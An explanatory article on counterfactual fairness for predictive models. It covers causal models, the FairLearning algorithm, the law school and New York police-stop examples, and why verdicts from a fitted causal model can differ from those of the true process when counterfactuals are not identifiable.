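# Counterfactual fairness tests that rest on a fitted causal model, and when their verdicts can be wrong

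## What does counterfactual fairness ask of a predictor?

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for whether a predictive model treats a person fairly with respect to a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that should not affect the prediction. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) with uses such as lending, insurance pricing and predictive policing in mind, where the training data may reflect past discrimination.

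A law school might use a model to predict an applicant's first-year grades from her entrance test score, and want to know whether the prediction is biased by race. Under counterfactual fairness, the prediction is fair to her if the model would have predicted the same grades had she been of another race, allowing for how that would have changed her test score and anything else her race has affected.

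A person has only one race and one test score, so we have to calculate the score she would have had if her race were different. That requires an explicit account of how race and everything else combine to produce test scores.

### Causal models and counterfactuals

A structural causal model uses equations to describe what causes what. Some of its variables are observed, here the protected attribute A and the test score X. The others are background variables, U, which are unobserved causes that nothing else in the model affects. Each observed variable has an equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes and some background variables. A probability distribution over U completes the model. Once U has a value, the equations determine everything else, so *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) treats a particular value of U as standing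 for a particular person at a particular time.

The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In fairness research, the graph normally has no loops. The descendants of A are the variables that one can reach from A by following arrows forward, and every other variable is a non-descendant.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. Formally, one deletes the variable's own equation, writes a constant in its place, and leaves all the other equations alone. Leaving them alone is an assumption, known as autonomy, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, note that it can fail, for instance when a treatment changes the way in which patients report their outcomes. (Whether race or sex admits such an operation at all is controversial.)

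A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for the same person if another variable had been different. It goes beyond an intervention because it uses what actually happened. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 if you call a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is no better or worse than calling tails, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

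The calculation of a counterfactual has three steps, with standard names:

1. **Abduction.** Infer U from the person's data. If the data do not determine U exactly, the result is a probability distribution over the values of U that fit them.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for A with the new value.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute everything downstream of A, using the changed equations and the U from the first step.

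The person stays the same person through all this because U stays the same.

### The definition

Write Ŷ for the prediction and Y for the outcome that it is meant to predict. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for any person with features X = x and attribute A = a,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that the attribute can take. Here Ŷ with the subscript a′ is the prediction that the three steps give for this person with A set to a′, and the bar means "given".

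For someone whose attribute is a and whose other recorded features are x, counterfactual fairness requires that the chance of the predictor returning y be the same whether her attribute is set to a, its actual value, or to a′. Both sides of the equation condition on her actual record, so it compares one person with herself. The equation uses probabilities rather than plain predictions because her record may leave some doubt about her U.

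The definition of counterfactual fairness does not include the outcome Y, so a predictor can satisfy it and still be useless. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, gives the example of a coin flip. A perfectly accurate predictor can also violate the definition. Suppose race affects who defaults on a loan because prejudiced employers make it harder for some borrowers to keep a job. A model that forecasts every default correctly would then give some borrowers a different prediction if their race were different. Kusner and colleagues count this as a merit, because the criterion rules out predictions that carry an existing injustice forward. Silva, one of those colleagues, concedes that the borrower still faces the prejudice after the bank has made its fair prediction, and that a loan that fails may leave him worse off.

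In its basic form, the criterion also forbids every effect of A, direct or indirect. The usual test case is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973. As Loftus and colleagues recount, the university admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women, although the rates within departments were about equal; more women had applied to the most selective departments. Whether an effect of sex through choice of department is unfair depends on how one views that choice. One may regard it as the applicant's own, in which case Kusner and colleagues offer a variant of the criterion that blocks only the causal paths somebody has judged unfair. Or one may hold, as Loftus and colleagues do, that applicants do not choose free of outside influence. Mathematics cannot settle which view is right, so someone has to decide before the calculation starts, just as someone has to decide which attributes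 to protect.

### A sufficient condition

Lemma 1 of the 2017 paper gives the most direct way to build a predictor that satisfies the definition. A predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of non-descendants of A.

To prove this, let W be a non-descendant of A. No chain of arrows leads from A to W, so A does not appear in the equation for W or in the equations for any of W's causes. Abduction gives the same distribution over U on both sides of the definition, because both sides start from the same record. Action changes only the equation for A. When prediction recomputes W, it uses no equation that contains A, so W is unchanged. Anything computed from W alone is therefore unchanged too.

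The background variables U are non-descendants of the protected attribute by construction, so any function of U is fair. Observed non-descendants are scarce in practice. Race and sex plausibly affect grades, test scores, income and address, and Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, describe cases with usable unaffected variables as virtually non-existent. Most applications therefore have to use an estimate of U.

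The lemma gives a sufficient but not necessary condition. A predictor can use a descendant of A as an input and still be fair if the influence of A cancels out overall, as in the following example.

### One applicant, two predictors

Suppose that test scores, on some standardized scale, arise as

X = A + U,

where A is 0 or 1 and U follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) independently of A. Membership of the group coded 1 is worth one point on the test. The applicant has A = 0 and X = 1.2.

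The abduction step infers the applicant's U from her data, giving U = X − A = 1.2. The action step sets A to 1, and the prediction step computes X = 1 + 1.2 = 2.2, the score she would have had in the other group. If we knew nothing about the applicant, we could predict only that an intervention setting A to 1 would give a score somewhere around 1.

A predictor that returns the test score, Ŷ = X, gives her 1.2 as things are and 2.2 in the counterfactual, so it is not counterfactually fair. A second predictor, Ŷ = X − A, gives her 1.2 − 0 = 1.2 as things are and 2.2 − 1 = 1.2 in the counterfactual. Its two predictions match for every applicant because X − A equals U, so it is counterfactually fair by Lemma 1.

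The fair predictor can give different predictions to people with identical scores, which may look odd. A second applicant, for example, also has a score of 1.2 but is from the group coded 1. His U is 0.2, so X − A gives him 0.2, a full point less than the first applicant, yet the predictor is fair to both. Kusner and colleagues reply in their supplement that matching people on score compares different people, with different U, whereas the criterion compares each person with his or her own counterfactual. That seems a good reply if the equation is right, because his score includes the extra point and hers doesn't. But it depends entirely on the equation, and Loftus and colleagues mention, in connection with another criterion, that treating otherwise similar people differently by group is illegal in some cases.

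### Leaving the attribute out

The fair predictor above uses A, and the unfair one does not. This contradicts the common intuition, known as fairness through unawareness, that a model is fair as long as the protected attribute is not one of its inputs.

Kusner and colleagues use car insurance to show how ignoring race can make prices unfair. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also tend to prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car color and ignores race will therefore overcharge members of that race. If it also considers race, it can tell how far a red car indicates aggression and how far it indicates race.

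The law school example works the same way. Suppose that later performance Y equals U and that the two groups are equal in size. A least-squares regression of Y on the score alone gives the prediction 0.8X − 0.4. This is 0.56 for the applicant and 1.36 in her counterfactual. A regression on both X and A recovers X − A exactly, so it is fair.

Including A as an input doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness either. If A also affects Y directly, the same regression on both inputs keeps a term in A, and the predictor is unfair by this definition.

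### Switching the attribute in the record

When Kusner and colleagues change A, they hold constant only what does not causally depend on it. The test score does depend on A, so it has to change too. Another shortcut is to change the entry for A in a person's record, leave everything else as it was, including the test score, and see whether the output changes. Some descriptions of counterfactual fairness amount to this. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), for example, describes the criterion as altering a person's demographic information while other attributes remain constant.

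*CAFP* (2026) uses the shortcut to correct a model's predictions. Its method runs the model once with the true value of A and once with the switched value, leaving X unchanged, and averages the two outputs to approximate counterfactual fairness without a causal model. For the predictor X − A, the average is X − 0.5. The table shows what each predictor returns for the applicant.

| Predictor | Actual record (A = 0, X = 1.2) | A switched, X kept (A = 1, X = 1.2) | Counterfactual (A = 1, X = 2.2) |
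|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| X − A | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| X − 0.5 (average) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The switching test gets all three wrong. It passes the test score, which is unfair, and it fails X − A, which is fair. Averaging then turns the fair predictor into an unfair one. The switch does detect direct use of A by the model, which is worth knowing but is not the same as counterfactual unfairness. Current work that follows the original definition, such as *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026), recomputes X after changing A.

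### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every protected group, so that P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′). Anyone with the predictions and group labels can check it without a causal model.

In the law school example, counterfactual fairness and demographic parity agree. X − A satisfies parity because it is standard normal in both groups, while X violates it because its mean is 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that the two criteria are basically equivalent, which would make causal modeling unnecessary.

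Half of the argument holds under a condition. If A has no causes in common with the other variables, then a predictor that gives each person what she would have received in the other group must also give the two groups the same distribution. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for the admissions case, assuming no unmeasured confounding, that is, no unobserved common cause of two or more variables in the model. Under that assumption a failure of parity is enough to refute counterfactual fairness. Without the condition the implication breaks down. A mother's race is a cause of her child's race. If a modeler protects only the applicant's own race, then a predictor that uses the mother's race satisfies Lemma 1 and will still differ sharply between groups. (Kusner and colleagues would say that the modeler should have protected both.)

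Parity does not imply counterfactual fairness, even when X = A + U. Suppose the school admits applicants from group 0 if they score above 0, and tosses a coin for each applicant from group 1. Half of each group gets in, so parity holds. But the group 0 applicant who scored 1.2 is certain to get in, and she would have had a one in two chance if she had belonged to group 1.

A theorem by Rosenblatt and Witter seems to exclude such cases. They start with a predictor that satisfies parity, then choose a causal model to fit it by declaring the predictor's own output to be the background variable U. The predictor then depends only on U, so it passes the test. Silva objects that this confuses a mathematical construct with a cause. The objection seems right, because if analysts could choose the model to suit the predictor, every predictor with parity would pass and the criterion would add nothing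 to parity. The criterion differs from parity only when the model is meant to describe how the applicant's score came about.

### The true process and the fitted model

We therefore distinguish the true process, M*, which is the causal mechanism that generated the data, from the fitted model, M, which an analyst assumes and estimates from data. The star follows *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021). The paper proves that even if a neural network reproduces the observed data of M* exactly, in almost all cases this does not guarantee that it will match M* on interventions or counterfactuals.

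The school is asking what its applicant would have scored under M*, and what the predictor would then have returned. But every step of the calculation uses M. Abduction infers U from the equations of M, and prediction runs those same equations forward. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this. Their definition begins by assuming that a causal model is given, and their method takes M as "available by assumption". Silva likewise separates the definition from its application to a model that may be wrong.

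A small estimation error can make the verdict under M differ from the verdict under M*. Suppose M* is X = A + U, as before, but the school, working from a small sample, estimates X = 0.6A + U and adopts the predictor X − 0.6A. Under M, the applicant's counterfactual score is 1.8, and the predictor returns 1.2 for both her actual and counterfactual scores, so the verdict is "fair". Under M*, her counterfactual score is 2.2, and the predictor returns 1.6 for it instead of 1.2.

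More data would fix that mistake, because the gap between the group averages would settle near 1. Other mistakes would remain with any amount of data. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and even the same experimental results, and these can give the applicant different counterfactual scores.

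## How does a fitted model produce the fairness verdict?

Kusner and colleagues turned their definition into a procedure called FairLearning. It takes a training set and a causal model M, and returns a predictor meant to be fair according to M.

### The FairLearning algorithm

By Lemma 1, a function is counterfactually fair if it uses only the background variables U and observed variables that A does not affect. FairLearning searches for the most accurate function of this kind, g. This function could be a regression or a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters θ.

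1. The modeler assumes a causal model M and estimates its parameters from data.
2. For each person in the training set, the algorithm draws several samples of U from P(U | x, a), the distribution that M implies for someone with that record. This is the abduction step. Where no formula for the distribution exists, Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, approximates it.
3. The algorithm copies each person's row once for every sampled U. It then picks the θ with which g best predicts the outcomes Y from U and the unaffected variables.
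4. For a new person with record x\*, a\*, the algorithm reports the average of g over the values of U that fit the record:

$$\tilde{Y} = E[\,g_\theta(U, x^*_{\text{unaffected}}) \mid x^*, a^*\,]$$

The outcome Y can help estimate M in the first step, but it plays no part in abduction. A law school does not know an applicant's first-year grades when she applies, so it cannot use them as evidence about her U.

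In the earlier example, where X = A + U, an applicant's record determines U. Every sample of U for that applicant equals X − A, so the algorithm reduces to regressing Y on X − A.

The third step optimizes only for accuracy in predicting Y, so it cannot correct a mistake in M. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) notes this separation between inferring the latent variables and learning the predictor, and suggests that combining the two might be preferable.

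### When the record does not determine U

The function g is fair by Lemma 1, but the applicant receives an average of g over the possible values of U, and that average depends on her whole record, including the parts that A has affected. If x and a determine U, there is only one value to average over and the average is as fair as g, but otherwise it may be less fair.

Suppose half of the applicants in each group are well prepared (K = 1) and half are not (K = 0), and K is the only background variable. In group 0, only well-prepared applicants pass the entrance test. In group 1, everybody gets intensive coaching and passes. The predictor g(K) = K is counterfactually fair, because an applicant's preparation doesn't depend on her group. But the school cannot see K, so it reports the average of K given the applicant's record.

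| Record | Reported prediction |
|---|---|
| Group 0, passed | 1 |
| Group 0, failed | 0 |
| Group 1, passed | 0.5 |

A group 0 applicant who passed gets a prediction of 1. If she had belonged to group 1, she would still have passed, but the school would have reported 0.5. The reported prediction is therefore unfair to her, even though the model is correct.

In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues accept that when the record does not determine U, the prediction will typically depend on A after averaging over U. They reply that this is a comparison between different people. But the example compares one applicant with herself, so their reply doesn't cover it. One could make the two predictions equal by using the distribution of U from her actual record in both cases. But if she had been in the other group, the school would have had a different record and would have used that one.

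Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing*, evaluate predictors as the example does. They recompute the features with A changed, feed those to the predictor, and average over the values of U that fit the actual record. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, prove that if the record determines U, a predictor is fair exactly when it gives the same output for a person's actual and counterfactual records.

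In some models the averaging does no harm. If X = A + K + E, where K and E are independent standard normal variables, the average of K given the record is (X − A)/2. When K and E are held fixed, changing A changes X by the same amount, so the average does not change. Whether Lemma 1's guarantee holds for FairLearning thus depends on the equations in M.

The problem also seems to arise in practice. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, built a predictor from sampled U and an average of each person's actual and counterfactual features, and proved that it satisfies the criterion perfectly. But when they tested it on law school data, changing a student's sex, the protected attribute, moved the prediction by 0.066 on average under one fitted model and by 0.108 under another, compared with about 0.135 for an ordinary regression. The prediction probably changed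 because the predictor draws a new U when it receives the counterfactual record, whereas the proof keeps U fixed. Zhou and colleagues similarly found in simulations that predictors based on U became less fair as they added more random error to the true U.

*Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) avoids U and considers only predictors built on observed features, because data do not generally identify the distribution of U given a record.

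### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to choose the inputs of a fair predictor, each resting on stronger assumptions than the one before.

At Level 1, the predictor uses only observed variables that A does not affect. The modeler has to know which variables these are, but needs no equations. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018), a later paper on policy interventions, points out that equations for the affected variables would generally need assumptions that even randomized trials cannot test. But few observed variables are unaffected by A.

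Level 2 adds latent variables, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the observed ones with some randomness. Test scores and grades can now inform the prediction as evidence about the latent variable. But the modeler has to claim that the latent variable exists, that it affects the scores in a particular way, and that A does not affect it. According to the paper, these claims should rest on explicit domain knowledge.

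At Level 3 the model is fully deterministic. Each observed variable equals a function of its causes plus an error term, as in X = A + U, and the predictor takes the error terms as inputs. Because these terms can be calculated exactly from the record, Level 3 extracts the most information and doesn't require averaging over their possible values.

The additional assumption is that each person keeps the same error term when A changes. Zuo and colleagues show that, for law school applicants, the counterfactual test score is then the actual score plus a fixed number of points, which is the fitted effect of race or sex. The same change in race or sex shifts everyone's score by the same amount. In reality, discrimination might lower one student's score by ten points and another's not at all, which an additive model cannot represent. Silva adds that no experiment could distinguish X = A + U from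 a rival model in which each value of A has its own error term. He also says that the original paper used one-dimensional errors to illustrate the method and never proposed them as a universal model.

### The law school experiment

The main demonstration in the 2017 paper uses a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey records each student's race, sex, entrance exam score (LSAT), grade-point average before law school (GPA) and first-year average grade (FYA). The task is to predict FYA without bias by race or sex.

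Level 1 was unavailable, because the authors believed that race and sex bias all three scores. For Level 2 they postulated a latent variable K, the student's knowledge. With R for race and S for sex, the model is

$$
\begin{aligned}
K &\sim \text{Normal}(0,\ 1)\\
\text{GPA} &\sim \text{Normal}(\alpha_1 + \beta_1 K + \gamma_1 R + \delta_1 S,\ \sigma)\\
\text{LSAT} &\sim \text{Poisson}(e^{\alpha_2 + \beta_2 K + \gamma_2 R + \delta_2 S})\\
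\text{FYA} &\sim \text{Normal}(\beta_3 K + \gamma_3 R + \delta_3 S,\ 1)
\end{aligned}
$$

The Poisson distribution is a standard choice for counts. The paper estimates σ, the constants α and the weights β, γ and δ from the data. It then infers K for each student with the statistical software Stan and uses K to predict FYA. It calls this predictor Fair K.

The first line of the model matters most for fairness. It gives K the same distribution in every racial group, so the model attributes any average difference in scores between the groups to the effects of race and none of it to knowledge. The modeler's assumption may well be reasonable, but the data don't establish it, because a model in which average knowledge differed and the effects of race were correspondingly smaller could fit just as well.

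The Level 3 method regresses GPA and LSAT separately on race and sex and keeps the residuals, the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. The residuals estimate the model's error terms, which may be correlated with each other. A predictor called Fair Add then predicts FYA from the residuals.

The authors trained on 80% of the students and measured the root-mean-square error on the other 20%. They compared the two fair predictors with two ordinary ones.

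| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

Fairness reduced accuracy only slightly here. Fair K's error is about 6% larger than Full's, and Fair Add's is about 5% larger. The small difference may be partly due to the data, which Silva describes as having a relatively low signal-to-noise ratio. If no predictor can forecast first-year grades well, making one fair can't reduce its accuracy by much.

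Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 reduced the prediction error by 0.011, but this is not evidence that the errors are additive. The table shows how well each predictor matches real grades, and the predictor that uses race directly matches them best.

### The fairness check

The errors in the table come from real students, but fairness could not be checked on real data because nobody observes a student's grades under another race. So Kusner and colleagues assumed that the Level 2 model was the true model of the world. They fitted it to the survey and used it to generate two kinds of data, one with each student's actual race and sex and one with a counterfactual race or sex. They then fitted the two ordinary predictors, Full and Unaware, to the generated data and plotted the distribution of predicted grades for each kind. If a predictor is fair, its two curves should coincide.

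For Full, the curves differed under every change of race. Unaware's curves also differed, but it came closer to being fair. Under a change of sex, both predictors looked fair. The paper attributes this last result to the fitted weights, which are 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women in the GPA equation, and 1.1 for both in the LSAT equation. The predictors passed for sex because the model contains almost no effect of sex on their inputs.

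Comparing curves is also a weaker test than the definition requires. Two distributions can coincide even when individual students swap positions, with half gaining from the change and half losing. The paper raises this objection to criteria that constrain only average effects. Because race has no causes in the model, the curve for students of one race "changed" to another should, if the model fits, look much like the curve for actual students of that other race, apart from differences in the share of women. So the plots show roughly what a demographic parity check would have shown.

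Fair K and Fair Add do not appear in these plots. The paper calls them fair because of how they were built. Testing Fair K on the Level 2 model would have been circular. Fair K is designed as a function of K, which race does not affect in that model, so by Lemma 1 it would have passed whatever the 21,790 records contained, unless the averaging problem made it fail.

Fair Add, by contrast, was derived from the Level 3 model and could have been tested on the Level 2 model, though it would not have passed exactly. The LSAT equation at Level 2 contains an exponential, so a change of race multiplies the expected score instead of adding to it. Suppose the factor is 1.1, the average score in the first group is 35, and a student in that group has an expected score of 40. Her residual is 5. In the other group, her expected score would be 44 and the group average 38.5, so her residual would be 5.5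 and Fair Add would predict a different grade for her.

Chen and colleagues give a general result that subtracting group averages yields a counterfactually fair predictor if the background variables affect the score equally strongly in every group. At Level 2, the GPA equation meets this condition but the LSAT equation does not. The discrepancy might be small in the real data, but it makes the fairness of Fair Add depend on which of the paper's two models one believes.

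Later papers have kept the practice to varying degrees. Zuo and colleagues compared their method with a predictor that uses only variables unaffected by A. They put a dash in place of that predictor's unfairness score, explaining that the score is zero because of the inputs it uses. Zhou and colleagues came closer to a real test. They trained a generative model on the law school data, treated its counterfactuals as the truth, and hid them from the predictors, which had to make their own estimates and so could fail. But the "true" counterfactuals still come from a fitted model, and Zhou and colleagues concede that the lack of real ones makes methods for counterfactual fairness difficult to validate.

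### The authors' defense

In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues anticipate the charge of circularity, which is that their approach "obviously" does better on data from a model that obeys its assumptions. They call this criticism unwarranted because machine learning researchers typically assess causal methods through simulations in which the assumptions hold. They think experiments should test how competing methods behave with a limited amount of data. They treat validation of the causal model as a separate step with its own extensive literature, and leave robustness to later work.

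This is a reasonable defense of the experiment as a demonstration of an algorithm. A simulation with known assumptions can show whether the procedure works as designed, and this one showed that leaving out race does not make a predictor fair under the assumed model. The defense doesn't cover the claim that Fair K or Fair Add would treat actual applicants fairly, which requires the separate validation step.

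"Counterfactual Fairness" describes counterfactual assumptions as "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable. It treats the assumptions that remain after a model has passed the available tests as conjecture. It therefore recommends treating the model as provisional and revising it if, for example, new measurements of a hidden variable contradict it. Loftus and colleagues likewise write that structural equations with unobserved inputs cannot be tested without adding other assumptions that are themselves untestable.

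Some parts of a model can be tested. If the error terms are independent of A and the record determines them, any predictor that uses only those errors must satisfy demographic parity, as Kusner and colleagues note. One test is to compare the distribution of the residuals across racial groups. If their spread differs, the additive model is wrong, but equal spread doesn't confirm the model, because other models can imply it too.

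### Police stops in New York

The supplement to the 2017 paper contains a second illustration, based on 38,609 police stops of males in New York City in 2014. In the causal model, race and a single latent factor affect whether the officer frisked, searched or arrested the person or used force. The factor, labeled "Criminality", is meant to stand for whatever about a person, other than race, the police acted on. The model assumes that this factor is independent of race.

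The police made 5,659 arrests in these stops. According to the fitted model, there would have been 3,722 if everyone stopped had been White, and 6,439 if everyone had been Black Hispanic. The paper presents the model only to show how such an analysis would proceed, with the disclaimer "We do not claim that this model has a solid theoretical basis".

The reported arrest rates, 12.1% for White people and 19.8% for Black Hispanic people, provide a check on these totals. If the latent factor is independent of race, as the model assumes, then the White people stopped are typical of everyone stopped in all respects but race. Setting everyone's race to White should therefore produce an arrest rate of 12.1%, or about 4,670 arrests, some 950 more than the model gave. Setting everyone's race to Black Hispanic should produce about 7,640 arrests, some 1,200 more than the model gave. The published counterfactual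 totals therefore do not match what the model's own assumptions imply for these data, perhaps because the fitted model reproduced the arrest rates poorly or because the method of converting probabilities into arrests lowered both totals.

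## Why can a predictor judged fair be unfair under the real process?

The police-stop model seems to have reproduced its own data poorly, and anyone can see this by comparing the arrest totals. A harder problem arises when a fitted model reproduces the data perfectly, because many models can do so and still disagree about what would have happened to a particular person. A predictor can then be fair under the fitted model but unfair under the true process, and nothing in the data would show it.

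### Three kinds of question

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds of question in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* and link them to seeing, doing and imagining. They call the ordering Pearl's causal hierarchy, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who first studied it systematically. The table pairs their medical examples with matching questions about the law school applicant from earlier, who belongs to group 0 and scored 1.2.

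| Kind of question | Medical example | Law school example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What does a symptom tell us about a disease? | What do applicants from group 1 score? |
| Intervention | Will aspirin cure my headache if I take it? | What would applicants score if somebody set their group to 1? |
| Counterfactual | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | What would this applicant have scored in group 1? |

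*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) uses a hierarchy to rank causal fairness criteria and show how hard each one is to apply. Demographic parity belongs in the top row and counterfactual fairness in the bottom row.

Their survey also has an invented example in which equal observed firing rates hide a causal effect. A school system decides which teachers to fire, and some teachers suspect that it penalizes those who start the year with a low-scoring class. Overall, it fires 5.8% of teachers with low-scoring classes and 5.8% of those with high-scoring ones. In rich neighborhoods, where few classes score low, it fires 25% of teachers with a low-scoring class and 6.75% of the others. The system would fire 13% of all teachers if every teacher were given a low-scoring class, and about 4.4% if every teacher were given a high-scoring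 one.

These last two figures assume that the neighborhood affects the level of the class and not the other way round. If the arrow ran from class to neighborhood, the same records would imply no overall effect. So observational data alone don't determine the effect of an intervention, but they can when combined with a causal graph. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) proves that, in models with yes-or-no variables, the observed data determine the result of every experiment that sets variables to fixed values, provided that we know the graph, there are no hidden common causes, and every combination of values has some chance of occurring.

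Counterfactuals are harder. To answer a question about intervention, one can put some people in one condition and some in the other, and compare the two crowds. A counterfactual concerns one person in both conditions, and nobody is ever in both. (Testing the same person again later doesn't help much, because the person and the circumstances will have changed.)

Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem: for almost every structural causal model, data of one kind can't settle questions of the higher kinds without further assumptions. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero among all such models. Analysts who want a counterfactual therefore have to add assumptions, and only some assumptions are sufficient.

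### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions together fix its value. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, make this precise by comparing models. Collect all the structural causal models that satisfy the analyst's assumptions. A quantity φ is identifiable if any two of these models, M₁ and M₂, that generate the same distribution P of observed data also give the same value of φ:

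$$P^{M_1} = P^{M_2} \implies \phi(M_1) = \phi(M_2)$$

We can show that φ is not identifiable by finding two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data but give different values for φ.

The definition treats the whole distribution P as known, as if the analyst had infinitely many records, so whether a quantity is identifiable doesn't depend on sample size. In the earlier example, the school estimated X = 0.6A + U instead of X = A + U. A larger sample would have corrected that mistake, but no sample can correct a wrong guess about a quantity that is not identifiable.

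Whether a quantity is identifiable also depends on the assumptions. Suppose the school assumes that X = cA + U, where c is an unknown constant and U is independent of A. The gap between the group averages then gives c, which determines the applicant's counterfactual score, so that score is identifiable. Fewer assumptions allow more models, which makes disagreement among them more likely. The next example drops only the assumption that an applicant has the same U in both groups.

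### One set of data, many counterfactuals

The example is a version of one that Silva uses against the claim that counterfactual fairness is the same as demographic parity. Each applicant has two background variables, U₀ and U₁, and her test score is

$$X = \begin{cases} A + U_0 & \text{if } A = 0\\ A + U_1 & \text{if } A = 1 \end{cases}$$

Here U₀ is how far above or below the group 0 average she would score if she belonged to group 0, and U₁ is the corresponding difference for group 1. Both are standard normal and independent of A. Their correlation is ρ (rho), a number between −1 and 1.

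If ρ = 1, then U₀ and U₁ are equal for every applicant and the model reduces to X = A + U. If ρ = 0, knowing an applicant's standing in one group doesn't help us predict what it would have been in the other. If ρ = −1, then U₁ = −U₀, and the best applicants in one group would have been the worst in the other.

Every value of ρ produces the same data, because we observe only U₀ for an applicant from group 0 and only U₁ for an applicant from group 1. For any ρ, the recorded scores are therefore normal with variance 1 in both groups, with mean 0 in group 0 and mean 1 in group 1. Even if an experiment assigned applicants to groups at random, each applicant would still produce a single score, and the scores in each group would have the same distribution as before. The graph is also the same for every ρ, with a single arrow from A to X.

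Now take the predictor X − A, which was counterfactually fair when X = A + U. It returns U₀ for someone in group 0 and U₁ for someone in group 1. Moving a person from group 0 to group 1 therefore changes her prediction by U₁ − U₀. Across all applicants the average change is zero, and the mean squared change is

$$E[(U_1 - U_0)^2] = 1 + 1 - 2\rho = 2(1 - \rho).$$

For the applicant with A = 0 and X = 1.2, abduction gives U₀ = 1.2. Given that value, her U₁ is normal with mean 1.2ρ and variance 1 − ρ². The table lists the resulting values, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

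| ρ | Her score in group 1 | Her prediction in group 1 | Mean squared change, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.08 ± 0.44 | 1.08 ± 0.44 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 ± 1 | 0 ± 1 | 2 |
| −1 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 4 |

Her actual prediction is 1.2 in every row. At ρ = 1, it would also have been 1.2 had she been in the other group, so the predictor is fair to her. At ρ = −1, it would have been −1.2, a drop of 2.4 standard deviations.

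Suppose the school fits X = A + U, and so assumes ρ = 1, while the true process has ρ = −1. The fitted model matches every record and every possible experiment. Applied to this model, FairLearning returns a predictor based on X − A, and the verdict is "fair". Under the true process, that predictor is about as unfair as a predictor with its distribution could be.

Probably nobody believes that ρ = −1, but exact fairness requires ρ = 1, which is also a strong claim. Belonging to group 1 instead of group 0 adds 1 + U₁ − U₀ points to an applicant's score. This effect has mean 1 and variance 2(1 − ρ), so ρ = 1 is the additive model's assumption that a change of group shifts everyone's score equally. At ρ = 0.9, the effect is between about 0.1 and 1.9 points for most people.

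### Checks that cannot detect the error

The school might hope that one of its usual checks would reveal the problem. Demographic parity won't. X − A is standard normal in both groups at every ρ, so it passes perfectly whether the predictor is fair or not. Silva draws the general lesson with an imaginary adversary. Given any predictor that satisfies parity, the adversary can pick a world that explains the data but in which the predictor is not counterfactually fair. (A predictor that ignores the record altogether is an obvious exception.)

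Accuracy on new applicants doesn't help determine ρ either, because their records have the same distribution whatever ρ is. Even a million records would only give precise estimates of the two averages and the two variances, none of which depends on ρ. An analyst can include ρ as an unknown in a Bayesian model and get an estimate. But if the prior for ρ is independent of the prior for the averages and variances, the estimate will reflect only the prior for ρ.

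Measuring more about each applicant can narrow the range of possible values of ρ. Suppose the school finds a variable, unaffected by A, that accounts for 80% of the variation in scores in each group and works the same way in both. That part of an applicant's standing would be the same in the other group. Only the remaining 20% could differ, so ρ would be at least 0.6. The school still couldn't tell whether X − A is fair, because any ρ below 1 makes it unfair.

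### Predictors wrongly judged unfair

A wrong ρ can also make a fair predictor look unfair. Suppose the true process is X = A + U, so that ρ = 1, but a cautious analyst assumes that the two background variables are independent. The analyst's model fits the data just as well as the true one. Under that model, the predictor X − A has a mean squared change of 2, so the analyst rejects it even though it is fair to everybody.

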